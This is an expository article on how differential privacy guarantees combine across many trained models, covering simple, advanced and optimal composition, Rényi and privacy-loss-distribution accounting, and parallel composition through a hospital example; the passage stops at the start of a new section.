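# Differential privacy across many trained models: tight and loose composition, and the role of post-processing

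## What a privacy guarantee for a trained model says

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for computing on personal data. It sets a numerical limit on how much the output of a randomized algorithm may depend on any single record in the input. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 with published statistics in mind. In machine learning, the algorithm is the whole training procedure, and the output is the trained model.

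Suppose a hospital trains N = 10 models on the records of n = 10,000 patients, for tasks such as predicting readmission and flagging sepsis. Its engineers calculate a privacy guarantee for each model separately and get ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ every time (both are defined below; smaller values mean more privacy). The hospital gives all ten models to a partner, and its data protection officer wants a single ε and δ that cover the whole release.

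She cannot quote ε = 1 again. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) illustrates why with an employer who receives a regularly updated count of staff in cancer treatment. The count goes up by one on the day a new colleague starts. Either count alone is harmless, but together they suggest that the new colleague has cancer. Several models trained on the same patients can leak information in the same way, with each adding a little evidence about the same person.

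She can always add the ε values, so ten models with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of at most 10. This bound is correct but, as the arithmetic below shows, close to useless. How far the true figure is below 10 depends on facts that the ten separate guarantees don't include.

### Datasets that differ in one record

The definition compares two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, which differ in one record. Two versions of "neighbouring" are common. Under add/remove, D′ is D with one record deleted or inserted. Under replace-one, D′ is D with one record replaced by a different one, so the datasets are the same size. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) uses add/remove for its image datasets, and *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) uses replace-one.

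Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so an algorithm with guarantee (ε, δ) under add/remove has (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) under replace-one, as Steinke shows. The hospital's (1, 10⁻⁶) would become roughly (2, 3.7 × 10⁻⁶). A replace-one guarantee holds unchanged under add/remove, provided the algorithm accepts a blank record as a stand-in for a missing one. The choice of definition hardly matters for adding up guarantees, as long as everyone uses the same one, but it does matter when training uses random samples. In a sample of fixed size k, another patient takes the place of one who is left out, which fits replace-one. If an independent coin flip decides whether each patient is included, leaving one out doesn't affect the others, which fits add/remove.

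Someone also has to decide what a record is. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, treats this choice as central to what the guarantee means. In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018), a record is one training example. If each of the hospital's training examples is one admission, a patient with twelve admissions has twelve records, and a guarantee for one record protects her much less than it protects a patient admitted once.

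### The definition

A training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The set S can be any set of models an outsider might care about, such as all models that assign a particular patient a high risk of relapse. The probabilities are taken over the random choices M makes during training, with the data held fixed. The guarantee is therefore a property of the training algorithm, and ε cannot be determined from the weights of a finished model. The models can still reveal general findings that also hold for patients outside the dataset, such as that a drug raises blood pressure.

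Under pure differential privacy (δ = 0), one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and 22,000 for ε = 10.

The definition is equivalent to a limit on attacks by someone who knows every record except one and wants to tell from the output whether the dataset was D or D′. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) give this limit in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*. If the attacker accepts a false positive rate of a, the true positive rate is at most the smaller of e^ε·a + δ and 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − a − δ). When a is 1%, the true positive rate for one of the hospital's models, at (1, 10⁻⁶), is at most 2.7%. For all ten, at the summed (10, 10⁻⁵), the limit is above 99.99%, so the officer who adds the parameters gets a valid guarantee that rules out almost nothing.

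### Total variation distance and privacy loss

Setting ε = 0 isolates the effect of δ. The definition then requires Pr[M(D) ∈ S] − Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] ≤ δ for every S. The largest such difference over all S is the total variation distance between the two output distributions, so (0, δ)-differential privacy means exactly that this distance is at most δ for neighbouring datasets. If a fair coin decides between D and D′ and an attacker sees one output, the attacker's best guess about which dataset was used is right with probability ½ plus half the distance, or 55% at a distance of 0.1.

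Total variation takes no account of how sure the attacker is of any particular guess. The privacy loss does. For an output y it is the log-likelihood ratio

ln( Pr[M(D) = y] / Pr[M(D′) = y] ).

An output three times as likely under D as under D′ has a privacy loss of ln 3, about 1.1. A loss of zero means the output is no evidence either way, and a large positive loss means near-certainty that the data were D. The loss is random because y is random. Steinke points out that its distribution contains all the information relevant to telling D from D′, because by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no test beats one that sets a threshold on the ratio of the output's likelihoods under D and D′.

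Pure ε-differential privacy holds exactly when the privacy loss never exceeds ε, for any neighbouring pair in either order. For (ε, δ)-differential privacy, it is enough that the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ, but this condition is slightly stronger than necessary. If Z is the loss when y comes from M(D), the exact condition is that the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z)) is at most δ. An output whose loss is barely above ε adds almost nothing to that average, while an output that is possible under D but not under the neighbouring dataset adds its full probability.

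### What δ permits

An algorithm that picks one of n patients uniformly at random and publishes that patient's full record is (0, 1/n)-differentially private. If datasets D and D′ differ only in patient j's record, runs on them can differ only if the algorithm picks j, which happens with probability 1/n, so the total variation distance between the output distributions is at most 1/n. With 10,000 patients, the guarantee looks excellent, with ε = 0 and δ = 0.0001, even though every run exposes a patient's full record.

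The guarantee applies to each patient separately, and each patient does face a risk of only one in 10,000. An attacker trying to tell D from D′ guesses right 50.005% of the time. But the hospital is responsible for all its patients, and for it a breach is certain. If no two patients have identical records, the privacy loss is zero with probability 1 − 1/n and infinite with probability 1/n. A larger ε does not help, because no finite ε can bound an infinite loss.

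Canonne (2021), in *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?*, gives the general version, which is a (0, δ)-private algorithm that publishes a random fraction δ of the records unaltered. It exposes δn people, so the rule of thumb is to keep δ far below 1/n. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, report that practitioners often use 1/n^c for some c above 1, or a value small enough for cryptography. The hospital's δ of 10⁻⁶ is n^(−1.5). Ten models bring the summed δ to 10⁻⁵, still a tenth of 1/n, but a thousand would bring it to 10⁻³, which exceeds 1/n. As Terada and colleagues observe, no absolute criterion determines when δ is negligible, and whoever reports the guarantee can pick a larger δ to make ε look smaller.

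The algorithms people use in practice do not fail this way. For example, if an algorithm adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 4 to a single number to which one record can contribute at most 1, the privacy loss follows a normal distribution with mean 1/32 and standard deviation 1/4. It exceeds 1 about five times in 100,000 and exceeds 2 about twice in 10¹⁵. Here δ measures a thin tail of slightly worse outcomes, none of them catastrophic. But an algorithm that can fail catastrophically may have the same (ε, δ), so a bound that uses only this pair has to allow for that failure.

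### How the models come about

The usual way to train a neural network with such a guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, the algorithm draws a random batch of records and computes each record's gradient, the direction in which that record would push the model's weights. It clips any gradient longer than a fixed length C to that length, sums the results, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, and moves the weights by the noisy average. Clipping limits how much one record can contribute, and the noise masks a contribution of that size. Abadi and colleagues rejected adding noise only to the finished weights because, in general, there is no useful bound on how much those weights depend on one record, and enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model.

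The guarantee covers an attacker who has the model's weights, knows the full training method and may even control the other training records. The analysis assumes that an independent coin flip decides whether each record enters a batch, but the implementation shuffles the data and splits it into batches for efficiency.

An ensemble combines the predictions of N base models, usually by majority vote. In bagging, a common method, each base model trains on its own random subsample of k records. The base models may use DP-SGD, or ordinary training while another part of the system provides the privacy protection.

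The standard composition theorem gives a guarantee for several models together by adding up the ε values and the δ values of their separate releases. Post-processing, which is any computation on a private algorithm's output without using the private data again, leaves the guarantee unchanged.

### Three questions to keep apart

To get a tighter bound than the sum, the officer needs to know which records went into each model. The hospital may have used all 10,000 patients for all ten models, split the data into ten parts of 1,000 so that each patient's record went into only one model, or drawn a random sample of k patients for each model. These arrangements require different theorems, even if every model has the same (1, 10⁻⁶) guarantee.

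The hospital might release all ten models, release only the best one, or keep all ten on its own servers and answer queries with their majority vote. This choice doesn't change which records went into training. By post-processing, any privacy guarantee that covers all ten models also covers their vote. The vote may reveal much less than the models themselves, but proving a stronger guarantee for it requires an argument beyond post-processing.

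The reported privacy bound also depends on how much the analyst, the person who computes it, knows about each training algorithm. The attacker is assumed to know the algorithm already, so an analyst's ignorance protects no patient and only makes the bound looser, sometimes much looser. For a single DP-SGD run of 10,000 steps with 1% of the data in each batch, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues obtained ε ≈ 9.34 from a general-purpose composition theorem and ε ≈ 1.26 from an analysis that used the actual noise distribution.

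Reducing the privacy analysis to a single (ε, δ) pair after training loses further information. Gomez and colleagues examined a DP-SGD configuration from image classification. Its full privacy profile, the curve of δ against ε, limits an attacker to a true positive rate of at most 61% at a 10% false positive rate. The single pair at δ = 10⁻⁵ limits the true positive rate only to 99.95% at the same false positive rate.

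The 2020 US census shows the same thing outside machine learning. The Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for its redistricting data, and critics took the large ε as a sign of weak protection. Terada and colleagues traced this ε to a sum of rounded values for the separate components of the release. They found that, at a 1% false positive rate, the bureau's underlying guarantee limits an attacker as much as pure differential privacy with ε of about 4.25. The attacker's true positive rate can then be at most roughly 70%, whereas the published ε and δ allow nearly 100%.

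## Adding up the guarantees of many models, from the simple sum to the tight bound

The standard composition theorem holds for any training algorithms. If N algorithms have guarantees (ε₁, δ₁) to (ε_N, δ_N) and make their random choices independently of one another, then the joint release of all N models is (Σε_i, Σδ_i)-differentially private.

### Why the sum is valid

When every δ is zero, the proof is short. Let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, and fix any set of N models. Because the training runs are independent, the probability of getting exactly those models is a product of N probabilities, one per run. Replacing D by D′ multiplies the i-th probability by at most e^(ε_i), so it multiplies the product by at most e^(Σε_i). Equivalently, the total privacy loss is the sum of the N runs' losses, each of which is at most its own ε_i.

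A positive δ lets some outputs break the limit, and the proof has to set those outputs aside. Steinke does this by splitting each output distribution in two. Let P and Q be the distributions of one model under D and D′. Wherever P is greater than e^ε·Q, trim it down to e^ε·Q. The total trimmed off is at most δ, because the definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy limits exactly this excess. Trim Q against P in the same way. After a small adjustment that makes the two trimmed amounts equal,

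P = (1 − δ)P₁ + δP₂ and Q = (1 − δ)Q₁ + δQ₂,

where P₁ and Q₁ are within a factor e^ε of each other at every output, and P₂ and Q₂ can be anything. Training a model is then equivalent to tossing a very biased coin. With probability 1 − δ the model comes from the well-behaved P₁, and with probability δ it comes from P₂, which might be a copy of a patient's record.

All N models come from their well-behaved parts with probability c = (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)⋯(1 − δ_N). Now let P₁ and Q₁ stand for the joint distributions of all N models in that case. By the argument for δ = 0, they are within a factor e^(Σε_i) of each other. For any set S of joint outputs,

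Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ c·P₁(S) + (1 − c)
≤ e^(Σε_i)·c·Q₁(S) + (1 − c)
≤ e^(Σε_i)·Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + Σδ_i.

The last line uses the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several failures is at most the sum of their separate chances.

The result also holds when the engineers look at the earlier models before deciding how to train the next one. They might pick a larger network for sepsis because the readmission model did badly. The only condition is that each algorithm keeps its guarantee whatever the earlier models are.

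### Where the sum overstates the loss

Very little of the slack is in δ. The union bound replaces 1 − c with Σδ_i, and for the hospital's ten models the two values differ by less than one part in 200,000. The difference is noticeable only when the sum is large. For a thousand models with δ = 10⁻³ each, the sum is 1 and the exact value is 0.63, but both are too large for the guarantee to provide any real protection.

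The simple sum is much looser in ε than in δ. The total loss reaches Σε_i only if every model shows its worst loss at the same time and in the same direction. Steinke's example uses counts with Laplace noise, which has a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak at zero. Suppose a hospital publishes ten counts, a single patient raises each of them by one, and the noise gives each count ε = 1. The combined loss reaches 10 only if all ten noise values are positive, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Pure differential privacy must hold for every output, however rare, so with δ = 0 the correct answer for this release is ε = 10. The analyst can get a smaller ε only by accepting a slightly larger δ to cover the rare outputs.

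The theorem also does not account for which records went into which model, so its bound is the sum of all ten ε values even for a patient whose record went into only one. The bound covers an attacker who has all N models, even if the hospital publishes only their majority vote. The bounds in this section are for the case where every patient's record goes into every model and the hospital releases all the models.

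### Advanced composition

Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved in 2010 that allowing a slightly larger δ can greatly reduce ε. Their result, the advanced composition theorem, works because a model's typical privacy loss is much smaller than its maximum.

If a model has pure ε-differential privacy, its loss Z always lies between −ε and ε. The loss cannot be ε every time, because then every output would be e^ε times as likely under D as under D′, and the probabilities under D would add up to e^ε instead of 1. Steinke uses this constraint to show that the average loss is at most ½ε². For ε = 0.1, that is 0.005, a twentieth of the maximum loss.

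Over N independent models, the average total loss is therefore at most ½Nε². The total varies around its average with a standard deviation of at most ε√N, since positive and negative deviations partly cancel. A normal approximation would suggest how often the total exceeds a given threshold, but its error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, which is far larger than any acceptable δ. Steinke instead bounds the average of e^(tZ) for a positive number t. Such averages multiply across independent models, and they limit how often large totals can occur. The result, for N models that are each (ε, δ)-private, is a joint guarantee of

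ε_total = ½Nε² + ε√(2N ln(1/δ′)) and δ_total = Nδ + δ′,

where the analyst may choose any δ′ above zero. The 2010 version has Nε(e^ε − 1) as its first term, which is about twice as large when ε is small.

For a thousand models with ε = 0.1 each and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives 20.2, while the simple sum is 100. For the hospital's ten models with ε = 1 each, it also gives 20.2, because for a fixed δ′ it depends only on Nε², which is 10 in both cases. The hospital's simple sum is 10, so advanced composition gives a bound about twice as large. An analyst can always use the smaller of the two bounds. At δ′ = 10⁻⁵, advanced composition gives the smaller bound from 93 models on when ε = 1, and from 26 models on when ε = 0.1.

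When Nε² is small, the square-root term dominates and the total grows like √N. For a fixed total budget, the noise in each release has to grow in proportion to N under simple addition, but only in proportion to √N under advanced composition.

No better theorem can remove the √N in general. Steinke considers n people with N yes-or-no attributes each, and an (ε, δ)-private algorithm that publishes the N averages. If δ is at most 1/(100n) and N is at least 200(e^ε − 1)²n, then for some dataset the typical error per average is at least the smaller of √N/(16n(e^ε − 1)) and 0.1. The proof shows that accurate averages must correlate with the records behind them, while differential privacy keeps that correlation small. Attackers use the same correlation in practice to tell whether a particular person is in a dataset.

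### The worst algorithm that a guarantee allows

Advanced composition has the right growth rate but not the smallest possible constants. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, found the exact answer when all N guarantees are the same. They did it by identifying a single worst algorithm for each (ε, δ). It ignores the data except for whether the dataset is D or D′, and it has four possible outputs:

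| Output | Probability under D | Probability under D′ | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "certainly D" | δ | 0 | infinite |
| "probably D" | (1 − δ)e^ε/(1 + e^ε) | (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε) | ε |
| "probably D′" | (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε) | (1 − δ)e^ε/(1 + e^ε) | −ε |
| "certainly D′" | 0 | δ | (impossible under D) |

With ε = 1 and a tiny δ, the algorithm gives the right "probably" answer 73% of the time and the wrong one 27%.

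This algorithm is the worst case because its output is enough to imitate any other (ε, δ)-private algorithm M on the same two datasets. Steinke's construction uses the split into P₁, P₂, Q₁ and Q₂ from the proof above. It draws a model from P₂ when the output is "certainly D" and from Q₂ when it is "certainly D′". When the output is "probably D", it draws from the distribution (e^ε·P₁ − Q₁)/(e^ε − 1), and when it is "probably D′", from (e^ε·Q₁ − P₁)/(e^ε − 1). Both are probability distributions because P₁ and Q₁ are within a factor e^ε of each other. If the dataset was D, the e^ε-to-1 mixture of the two "probably" distributions is exactly P₁, so the drawn model has distribution P, just as if M had trained it. Similarly, if the dataset was D′, the drawn model has distribution Q.

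The recipe uses only the four-way output, never the data, so it is post-processing and cannot make D and D′ easier to tell apart. This is the data-processing argument. An attacker who has N four-way outputs can turn them into N models with the same distribution as the real ones, and so can do everything that an attacker with the real models can do. Any bound for N copies of the four-output algorithm therefore also covers N arbitrary (ε, δ)-private algorithms. No bound smaller than the tight one for these copies can hold for all (ε, δ)-private algorithms, because the four-output algorithm is itself (ε, δ)-private. The imitation still works when the engineers choose later algorithms after looking at earlier models, because the recipe for each model can depend on the models before it.

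What remains is counting. Suppose none of the N outputs is a "certainly". If ℓ of them are "probably D′" and the rest are "probably D", the total loss is (N − 2ℓ)ε. It exceeds (N − 2i)ε only when ℓ is less than i. Adding up the excess probability of those cases gives the optimal composition theorem. For every whole number i from 0 to N/2, the joint release satisfies

((N − 2i)ε, 1 − (1 − δ)^N(1 − δ_i))-differential privacy, with

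δ_i = Σ_{ℓ=0}^{i−1} C(N, ℓ)·(e^((N−ℓ)ε) − e^((N−2i+ℓ)ε)) / (1 + e^ε)^N,

where C(N, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ of the N models. All of these guarantees hold at once.

Three models with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0 make a small example. For i = 0 the sum is empty, and the guarantee is (1.5, 0), the same as simple addition. For i = 1,

δ₁ = (e^1.5 − e^0.5)/(1 + e^0.5)³ ≈ 2.833/18.58 ≈ 0.152,

so the release is also (0.5, 0.152)-private. On its own, a δ of 0.152 would be alarming, because it could mean that the algorithm exposes someone's record 15% of the time. The (1.5, 0) guarantee rules that out, since it means the loss never exceeds 1.5. The 0.152 comes from the one case where all three outputs are "probably D", which has probability 24.1% under D and 5.4% under D′. Using both guarantees limits an attacker more than using either alone would over the whole range of false positive rates. At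 a false positive rate of 10%, for instance, (1.5, 0) allows a true positive rate of 44.8% and (0.5, 0.152) allows only 31.7%.

Kairouz and colleagues plot the three theorems for 30 mechanisms that are each (0.1, 0.001)-private, and optimal composition gives the tightest limit on an attacker. The formula for simple addition gives a total ε of 3 at δ = 0.03. If the analyst accepts a total δ of 0.04, the formula for the 2010 version of advanced composition gives an ε of about 1.98, and the formula for optimal composition gives 1.0.

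If the hospital knows only that each of its ten models is (1, 10⁻⁶)-differentially private, even the exact theorem can't give it a total ε meaningfully below 10 at a small δ. The worst algorithm outputs "probably D" ten times in a row with probability 0.731¹⁰, or 4.4%, which is much too likely for a small δ to cover. Even if the officer doubles the total δ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, the smallest ε that holds for every set of ten such algorithms is 9.9998.

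### When the guarantees differ

The formula for δ_i requires all N models to have the same guarantee. Murtagh and Vadhan (2016), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, extended it to models with different guarantees. For a chosen total δ, the optimal ε is the smallest value that satisfies

Σ_S max(0, e^(Σ_{i∈S} ε_i) − e^ε·e^(Σ_{i∉S} ε_i)) / Π(1 + e^(ε_i)) ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)/Π(1 − δ_i).

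Here S, the set of models whose output was "probably D", runs over all subsets of the models, and δ_i is now the δ of model i. When the guarantees are equal, only the size of S matters, which leaves N + 1 cases, but when they differ there can be up to 2^N. A computer can handle the 1,024 subsets of ten models instantly, but a hundred models have about 10³⁰.

Murtagh and Vadhan proved that computing the tight bound exactly is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. No efficient method exists for this unless some widely held beliefs in computer science are wrong. The problem stays this hard even when every δ is zero and the ε values must sum to less than a fixed positive constant, however small.

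Approximating the optimal bound is much easier than computing it exactly. Their algorithm rounds every ε_i up to a multiple of a small unit, which leaves few enough possible totals to tabulate, then fills in the table one model at a time. The running time grows roughly as N³ divided by the permitted error η. The result is never below the optimum, and it is at most η above the optimum for a very slightly smaller δ. They built the method into a tool that helps researchers divide a privacy budget among the statistics they publish, so unequal guarantees are not much of an obstacle in practice.

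The problem is simpler when a hospital tightens its privacy policy partway through and its models have only two distinct values of ε. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (Cadir, Najib and Shkel, 2026) gives an exact method for this case when every model has δ = 0. If x models have one value and y have the other, the method considers at most (x + 1)(y + 1) combinations.

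Formulas short enough to calculate by hand give moderately looser bounds than the optimum. Kairouz and colleagues offer one that resembles Steinke's version of advanced composition, with a slightly smaller first term and an alternative to the logarithm that helps when δ′ is relatively large. In Murtagh and Vadhan's plots for mechanisms with δ = 0, this formula's bound is about 20% above the optimum, and the 2010 theorem's is about 30–40% above it. The gap was wider in the example with 30 mechanisms because the δ there was so large.

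### What "optimal" means here

Optimal composition gives the best possible bound when only the N pairs (ε_i, δ_i) are known. The bound has to cover the four-output algorithm, which satisfies the same pairs. Some real mechanisms also reach the bound. Kairouz and colleagues show that releasing a series of counts with geometric noise, a whole-number version of Laplace noise, leaks exactly as much as the theorem allows with δ = 0. Most training algorithms leak much less, and an analyst who knows the noise level can use the actual distribution of the privacy loss to prove a smaller bound. Steinke names this as the main reason for developing Rényi differential privacy (RDP).

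RDP summarizes the loss distribution with a series of averages. For a number α above 1, called the order, the Rényi divergence between the outputs under D and D′ is

ln(E[e^((α−1)Z)]) / (α − 1),

where Z is the privacy loss when the data were D, and E denotes the average. An algorithm has RDP value r at order α if this divergence is at most r for every neighbouring pair. Near α = 1 the divergence is close to the ordinary average loss, and a large α gives much more weight to rare, high losses.

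For independent releases the losses add, so the averages of e^((α−1)Z) multiply and their logarithms add. RDP values at the same order therefore simply add up, and they still do when each release depends on the results of earlier ones. To get back to the usual parameters, the analyst uses the fact that the probability of a loss above ε is at most E[e^((α−1)(Z−ε))]. An RDP value of r at order α therefore implies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

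ε = r + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

for any δ the analyst chooses. She does this for many orders and keeps the smallest ε.

A more recent method works with the privacy loss distribution (PLD). The total loss of independent releases is a sum of independent random quantities, so its distribution is the convolution of their individual distributions. Software rounds the possible losses to a fine grid and computes the convolution with a fast Fourier transform. For any ε, it then computes δ as the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z)), where Z is the total loss. A finer grid takes longer but can bring the result as close to the exact answer as the analyst likes. RDP usually gives a slightly higher bound, because converting its result to (ε, δ) loses some precision.

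### A hundred Gaussian releases

Suppose an analyst publishes 100 numbers. A single record can change each number by at most 1, and the analyst adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10 to each, so the ratio of sensitivity to noise is 0.1. The privacy loss of one release follows a normal distribution with mean ρ = 0.1²/2 = 0.005 and variance 2ρ = 0.01. The release's RDP value at order α is 0.005α.

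For one release at δ = 10⁻⁵, the best order is about 49, which gives ε = 0.245 + 0.240 ≈ 0.485. Adding up 100 such guarantees gives ε = 48.5 at δ = 10⁻³.

If the analyst adds the RDP values before converting to (ε, δ), the total at order α is 0.5α. The best order is then about 5.8, which gives ε = 2.90 + 2.40 ≈ 5.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This ε is about a ninth of the simple sum, and δ is a hundred times smaller. Part of the gain comes from changing the order. At order 49, which was best for a single release, the hundred releases together would have ε ≈ 24.7. An analyst who converts each release to (ε, δ) and keeps only that pair can no longer switch to a better order.

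| Method | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 48.5 | 10⁻³ |
| Advanced composition | 35.0 | 1.01 × 10⁻³ |
| Optimal composition | 29.9 | 1.01 × 10⁻³ |
| RDP, converted once at the end | 5.3 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Exact loss distribution | 4.4 | 10⁻⁵ |

The first three rows are calculated from 100 copies of the (0.485, 10⁻⁵) guarantee, and the last two from the noise level. Using the exact distribution also lowers ε for a single release from 0.485 to about 0.34, but adding up 100 of those still gives about 34.

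The big drop in the table comes between optimal composition and RDP. The pair (0.485, 10⁻⁵) allows an algorithm whose loss is 0.485 or −0.485 nearly every time. Over 100 releases, its total loss averages 11.5, with a standard deviation of 4.7. The Gaussian releases typically have losses of around 0.1, and their total averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. Both algorithms satisfy the same pair, so no theorem that uses only the pair can close this gap.

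The hospital's ten models show the same effect. Suppose each model has the same privacy loss as one Gaussian release with just enough noise to satisfy (1, 10⁻⁶), which requires a standard deviation of about 4.2 times the sensitivity. The exact distribution of the total loss then gives ε ≈ 3.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for all ten models together, whereas the (ε, δ) pairs alone gave ε = 10. An attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 1% has a true positive rate of at most 5.7%, while the summed parameters gave a limit of over 99.99%.

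DP-SGD is more complicated than a single Gaussian release because it takes many noisy steps on random batches. Accounting software calculates an RDP curve or a loss distribution for the whole training run, and the ten runs combine the same way as before. So the officer should ask the engineers for each model's noise level, batch sampling rate and number of steps, or for the full RDP curves, and convert only the combined result to ε and δ. Steinke notes that RDP accounting remains valid even if the engineers decide how much of the budget to use on the next model after looking at the previous ones, provided the total stays within a limit fixed in advance.

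### Two guarantees for each model

Sometimes the officer has more than one (ε, δ) pair per model but not the full loss distribution. For example, a report might list ε at two values of δ. She could compose each set of pairs separately and use both results, which is valid but not tight. Cadir and colleagues found the exact bound for N mechanisms that each satisfy two guarantees at once.

Their worst case is again a simple algorithm that outputs "probably D" or "probably D′", but now chooses at random between two levels of reliability. For a mechanism that is both (0.3, 0)-private and (0.15, 0.02)-private, this algorithm's loss is ±0.3 a quarter of the time and ±0.15 the rest of the time. With the (0.3, 0) guarantee alone, the worst case would be ±0.3 every time. The extra guarantee lowers the average squared loss per release from 0.09 to about 0.039, and this reduction adds up over many releases.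 Cadir and colleagues plot this example for 3 and 20 releases. The earlier methods come close to the exact bound for 3 but get rapidly worse as the number grows.

Cadir and colleagues also apply the result to Gaussian noise with a sensitivity-to-noise ratio of 1. They approximate the exact trade-off between an attacker's two error rates with two pairs of guarantees, one slightly too strict and the other slightly too lenient. Composing each pair 3 and 10 times gives upper and lower bounds close to the known exact answer. Using more guarantees per mechanism should narrow the gap further, but the exact formula for three or more is still a conjecture. Convolution by Fourier transform already gets arbitrarily close to the exact answer, though Cadir and colleagues consider it harder to use and more computationally demanding.

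## Models trained on separate parts of the data

The bounds so far assume that every patient's record goes into every model. If the hospital instead splits its 10,000 patients into ten parts of 1,000 and trains one model on each, a patient's record can affect only one of the ten models. The rule for this case is parallel composition. Suppose each record goes into at most one part, and the algorithm that trains on part i is (ε_i, δ_i)-differentially private under add/remove. The joint release of all N models then satisfies

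(max ε_i, max δ_i)-differential privacy.

The hospital's ten models together have a guarantee of (1, 10⁻⁶), whereas simple addition gives (10, 10⁻⁵).

The general rule comes from McSherry's *Privacy Integrated Queries* (2009), which describes PINQ, a platform for querying a sensitive database without seeing its records. Dwork and colleagues had used the idea in 2006 for noisy counts of disjoint groups, but they lost a factor of two because of how they defined privacy. A PINQ user can split a search log by query term and count the users behind each term, with the same total privacy loss as a single count. The software keeps a running total of ε for each part and draws on the overall budget only when the largest total rises. If two parts stand at 0.5 and 0.3, using another 0.2 on the second part takes nothing from the overall budget.

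### Why the other models drop out

Let D′ be D without record x, which belongs to part j. The other parts are the same in D and D′. When every δ is zero, the probability of any particular set of N models is again a product of N probabilities. Removing x changes only the j-th probability, by a factor of at most e^(ε_j), and the others cancel in the ratio between D and D′.

With a positive δ, take any set S of joint outputs and hold the other N − 1 models fixed. Let S_j be the set of models from part j that would complete a member of S. The guarantee for part j says that

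Pr[M_j(D_j) ∈ S_j] ≤ e^(ε_j)·Pr[M_j(D′_j) ∈ S_j] + δ_j.

The other models have the same distribution under D and D′, so averaging both sides over them gives the same inequality for S. The rule takes the maximum because the missing record could have been in any part.

The engineers may also look at earlier models before training the next one, and McSherry's proof allows for this. Models trained before model j have the same distribution under D and D′. Later models can depend on x only through model j, because their own training data are the same under D and D′, so they are post-processing of model j and reveal nothing more about x.

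The argument works for other privacy measures too. With RDP, the officer takes the largest of the models' values at each order α. *Making the Most of Parallel Composition in Differential Privacy* (Smith, Asghar and colleagues, 2021) proves a version for trade-off curves, which give the lowest false negative rate an attacker can achieve at each false positive rate. The joint release satisfies the highest convex curve that lies on or below all the models' curves. For Gaussian noise the curves never cross, so the result is the curve of the model with the largest sensitivity-to-noise ratio.

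When the parts' trade-off curves cross, taking the larger ε and the larger δ gives a looser limit than necessary. Suppose one part has a (1, 10⁻⁶) guarantee and another has (0.1, 0.01). The rule for pairs gives (1, 0.01), which allows a true positive rate of 3.7% at a false positive rate of 1%. But each patient is in only one part, and neither part's guarantee allows more than 2.7%. Taking the lower of the two curves at each point preserves the 2.7% limit, and Smith and colleagues prove this bound as an intermediate step. The definition of a trade-off curve requires convexity, and making the minimum convex raises the limit to about 3.7% again. An officer who only wants to report limits on attacks can use the minimum without making it convex.

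### When a record can switch parts

Under replace-one, changing one record can alter two parts. If the hospital splits its patients by department, replacing an oncology patient with a cardiology patient removes a record from the oncology part and adds one to the cardiology part.

*Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* (Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which no finite ε holds for the combined release. Each algorithm publishes the exact number of records in its part. On its own, each is perfectly private under replace-one (ε = 0), because replacing a record never changes the size of the dataset the algorithm receives. But when a record switches parts, the published sizes change from 1,000 and 1,000 to 999 and 1,001. Anyone who knows which department every other patient attended can then work out which one the last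 patient attended.

The counterexample works because each guarantee compares only parts of equal size. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues show that if each guarantee also covers the splitting step, so that it holds when someone replaces any one record in the full dataset, then for δ = 0 the tight bound on the joint ε is the sum of the two largest ε values. Ten models with ε = 1 each have a joint ε of 2. If one model has ε = 1 and the other nine have ε = 0.2 each, the joint ε is 1.2.

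The officer can also apply parallel composition under add/remove and then convert the result to replace-one. The ten models together then have the same guarantee as one converted model, about (2, 3.7 × 10⁻⁶). In *A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses*, Barrientos, Williams and colleagues (2021) chose add/remove for their tests on US tax and survey data because they needed parallel composition.

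Splitting the data by position in the file avoids the problem, because a replacement record takes the old record's position and stays in the same part. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues show that the maximum is valid under replace-one if a record's position, rather than its content, determines its part.

Public facts about the data can still link the parts. Suppose the hospital has published the exact number of diabetics among its patients. If the first part had one fewer diabetic, another part would need one more to match the published number, so two parts would change. *Blowfish Privacy* (2013), which extends differential privacy to data with publicly known constraints, shows that taking the maximum is valid if each constraint affects only one part.

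### When one record moves the others

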